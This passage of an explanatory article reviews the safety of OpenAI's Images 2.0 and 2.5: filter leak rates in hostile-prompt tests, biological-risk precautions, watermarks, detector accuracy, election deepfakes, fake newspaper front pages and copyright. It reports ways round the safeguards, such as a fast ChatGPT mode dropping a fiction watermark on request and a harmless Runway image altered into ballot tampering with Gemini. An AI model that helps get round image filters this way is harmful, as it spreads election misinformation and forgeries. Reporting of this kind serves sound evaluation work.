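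Ordinary requests are much milder than OpenAI's test prompts, so the 0.9% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users see such pictures. But even a small rate can matter at more than 3 billion images a week. If one request in 10,000 were as hostile as the test prompts, and the filters worked as well as they did in the test, about 2,600 prohibited pictures would get through each week.

A test that gives each prompt one or two tries also doesn't measure what a persistent user could do. If every attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a better than even chance of getting at least one prohibited picture. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and OpenAI can suspend accounts.

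OpenAI wrote the prompts, ran the test and chose the grader, so an outside test might have found more. Any harmful picture that the grader wrongly judged acceptable wouldn't be counted among the 27 or the 58. The test also didn't measure how many harmless requests the filters refused. In UltraText Bench, the filters blocked only five of more than 1,700 pictures of things like signs and receipts, which suggests that they refused few harmless requests.

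### Dangerous biology

The accuracy OpenAI advertised for diagrams also created a risk. The company asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous biological substances, then had a bioweapons expert assess the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert found the pictures accurate enough to potentially help.

OpenAI therefore took the precautions it would take for a model with "high" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It adapted its biological safety rules for images and had the safety model apply them to everything that users uploaded or Images 2.0 drew. OpenAI tested this filter on 772 pictures in the risk category and said it worked about as well as the equivalent text filter, but didn't publish the rates. Other AI models and human reviewers also look for misuse after the fact,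 and OpenAI sometimes suspends accounts that show a pattern of it.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests it already used for language models. The image model had to write out its reasoning and a final answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither version reached the "high" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. OpenAI kept the biological precautions anyway. That seems sensible, because answering questions in a picture is a different skill from drawing a useful diagram, and the new tests don't show that Images 2.5 was less capable of what had worried the expert in April.

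### Images 2.5 on a second test

OpenAI added a check to Images 2.5 that considers an uploaded picture and the requested edit together, since either may look harmless alone. It then ran the old and new models on the same set of hostile prompts. Images 2.0 returned unsafe pictures for 1.64% of the prompts, compared with 1.41% and 1.09% for the two versions of Images 2.5, Flare and Sunburst.

Images 2.0 looks almost twice as bad here as in its own system card, but the prompts were different, so the difference doesn't mean the safeguards weakened.

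The improvement in Images 2.5 could also have been luck. None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown to users was statistically significant, either overall or in any single category. The rate for political images fell from 1.06% to 0.35% with Sunburst, which would fit a drop from three unsafe pictures to one in a sample of 282 prompts. For some kinds of wrongdoing, the rate rose from 2.45% to 2.86% with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare, but that could be luck too. There is better evidence that the new models drew more safe pictures in response to hostile prompts, so the filters had less to block.

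OpenAI relied on its filters most for sexual images. Images 2.0 drew a safe picture for only 10.4% of the prompts in this category. The filters blocked 87.6%, and 2.07% got through. Sunburst drew a safe picture just as rarely, but only 0.52% of its pictures got through.

### Labels and watermarks

OpenAI labeled pictures from Images 2.0 in two ways. It included a record in the file, in an industry format called C2PA, that states where the picture came from. Anyone can remove this record by taking a screenshot. OpenAI also added an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the picture itself, meant to survive copying. The company used internal tools to help identify watermarked pictures, so outsiders depended partly on its cooperation.

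With Images 2.5, OpenAI adopted SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, for pictures made in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Google already used SynthID for Nano Banana Pro. A shared watermark could make AI-generated pictures easier to identify, because one tool could in principle recognise those from both companies. But a picture without a watermark may still be fake, since many other generators don't add one.

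Google also put a visible mark on many of its pictures. On those from Nano Banana Pro, it was in the bottom left corner, where anyone could crop it out. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Gemini had stopped adding the mark to pictures that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, made in its tests. Even a mark that can be cropped out helps when a deceiver is careless or when people forward a picture without knowing its origin.

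Most people who doubt a picture won't use a specialised tool. They may ask a chatbot instead, but chatbots are bad at spotting fakes. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center showed several chatbots fake election images, and most called them authentic, sometimes including images they had generated themselves. The chatbots failed again after a California law began requiring AI companies to offer the public free detection tools. NewsGuard had also found that three leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, failed to recognise Sora's videos as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of its prompts.

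### Detecting gpt-image-2 pictures

Detection software looks for traces that image generators leave in the pixels, or for details that don't make sense. Much of it works well on images from older generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve detectors, some of them retrained versions of others. One detector, FOX, scored 99.8 on images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, but 76.3 on those from gpt-image-2. The twelve detectors' scores for gpt-image-2 ranged from 48.6 to 76.4.

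However, nine of the twelve detectors did better on OpenAI's newer model, gpt-image-2, than on its predecessor, GPT Image 1.5, even though the newer model's pictures scored higher with voters and on benchmarks. A picture can look more realistic to people and still contain more traces that software can detect.

Text makes detection harder in some cases. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on 12,095 text-heavy pictures, some real and some from gpt-image-2. Methods that compare neighbouring pixels did best overall, but they struggled with structured layouts and with pictures edited in common ways. Language models that can interpret images had trouble with highly organised text. Images 2.0 had become good at producing forms and receipts, which are more useful for fraud than pictures such as landscapes.

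The best result came in May from a team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, which reported that its own detector was 95.77% accurate on gpt-image-2 pictures, while several earlier detectors scored below 51%. But the team's paper, *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), had the smallest sample, with only 71 pictures, of which the detector classified 68 correctly. The team also seems to have used only generated pictures, in which case a detector that called everything fake would have scored 100%.

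Social media sites routinely compress and resize images, which can make even a good detector much less accurate. On a larger set of pictures from other sources, Ant Group's detector was 91.8% accurate, but its average accuracy fell to 76.2% after compression and 69.2% after resizing.

*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that existing detectors became less reliable on pictures from both gpt-image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. NewsGuard found that leading detection tools also often declared authentic images fake, which could help a politician dismiss a genuine photograph.

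### Election pictures and fake front pages

Most of the evidence about misuse since April comes from researchers who tried to make harmful pictures on purpose. It shows what the tools would do, but not how often people used them to deceive. In October, however, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. Ahmed says they used it for the journalists' personas and the text, and he doesn't mention generated pictures.

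The Brennan Center tested image, video and audio tools between February and August 2026 and repeated its image tests in October. Every tool produced convincing fakes in the first round, including ballot-stuffing scenes and a government memo about ineligible voters. One version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo without a watermark labeling it as fiction, but the fast version removed the watermark on request. This difference mattered because chatbot companies often reserve their slower modes for paying customers. Some of these tests may have predated Images 2.0.

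By October OpenAI had fixed the problem. The fast version drew the memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused to draw it. ChatGPT consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that, of the companies whose image generators they retested, only one, apparently OpenAI, had made real safety improvements.

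Six days later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported much worse results, with OpenAI's new image generator producing false images about candidates in the American midterm elections in 80% of tests. The results may differ because the Brennan Center asked for scenes of election fraud, while NewsGuard asked for embarrassing falsehoods about particular candidates. OpenAI could easily have tightened its rules for one kind of request and not the other.

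NewsGuard's result is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own test, in which about 1% or less of the political prompts produced an unsafe picture. OpenAI counted violations of its own policy, whereas NewsGuard counted pictures that supported a false claim. If the policy permits a false but not especially graphic picture of a politician, the filters can let it through while working as OpenAI intended. The low leak rates in the system cards are therefore little evidence of how well the filters block political misinformation.

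Fake news pages show the same weakness, and the better text rendering that helped businesses make menus and posters also helped forgers make these pages. In August the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots to make posts that imitated real news outlets and carried eight false claims, such as the German chancellor's resignation. ChatGPT made almost all of them, and its posts were the most convincing, according to Notebookcheck. Gemini imitated the *New York Times* and the BBC, Microsoft's Copilot added a visible AI label, and Meta AI refused. German outlets were easier to fake than English-language ones, which suggests that the companies had put less work into safeguards for other languages. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still readily made false front pages of real newspapers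 about European leaders.

Google was no stricter, at least before Images 2.0. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims about politics, health and well-known companies. It made a convincing picture for every claim on the first attempt, including nine that involved public figures. It sometimes added persuasive details that weren't in the prompt, such as a real news presenter. Google's policy forbids people to use its AI to mislead others about elections or health, but Chomnalez and Rubinson found no stated penalty. The 100% for Google and the 80% for OpenAI come from tests that used different claims on different dates, so they don't show that OpenAI's safeguards were better.

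Thinking mode often replaces a harmful picture with a harmless one, which OpenAI's tests count as a safe result, but someone could then add the harmful content with another company's tool. When the Brennan Center asked Runway, another image and video generator, for a scene of someone tampering with postal ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. The researchers uploaded that picture to Gemini, which changed the letters to ballots.

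### Artists and copyright law

Artists object to companies training image generators on their work, usually without asking or paying them, and to the generators now competing with them for commissions. No filter can fix either problem. Ina Fried of Axios, who uses the tools for football cards and party colouring pages, had heard this complaint from artist friends.

In a reply to Fried about creativity, Adele Li of OpenAI said she wanted people to "express their own individualism". Her reply doesn't address the complaint about consent and pay, and a generator with a wider range of styles could even compete with more artists.

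The Images 2.5 system card describes the training data in general terms, as publicly available information from the internet, material from partners, and data from users and hired trainers. OpenAI says it filters out some personal information and sexual material. A picture can be publicly available online without the artist having agreed to its use in training, and the system card doesn't mention paying artists.

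American copyright law protects particular works and characters but generally not styles, so a picture in the style of Studio Ghibli is harder to challenge than one of Mickey Mouse. Disney's characters were therefore a bigger legal risk for OpenAI than the Ghibli-style pictures that had made its image generator famous.

Lawsuits against other companies show that still images also carry legal risks. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. Getty Images, a photo agency, mostly lost its London case against Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims, finding that the model didn't store copies of Getty's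 photographs, but it upheld a narrow trademark claim about pictures that reproduced Getty's watermark.

OpenAI can reduce the risk of a case like Disney's by blocking images of famous characters before users see them. That doesn't address claims about training, which concern copies a company made before anyone typed a prompt. Closing Sora did not undo OpenAI's earlier use of pictures to train its image models.
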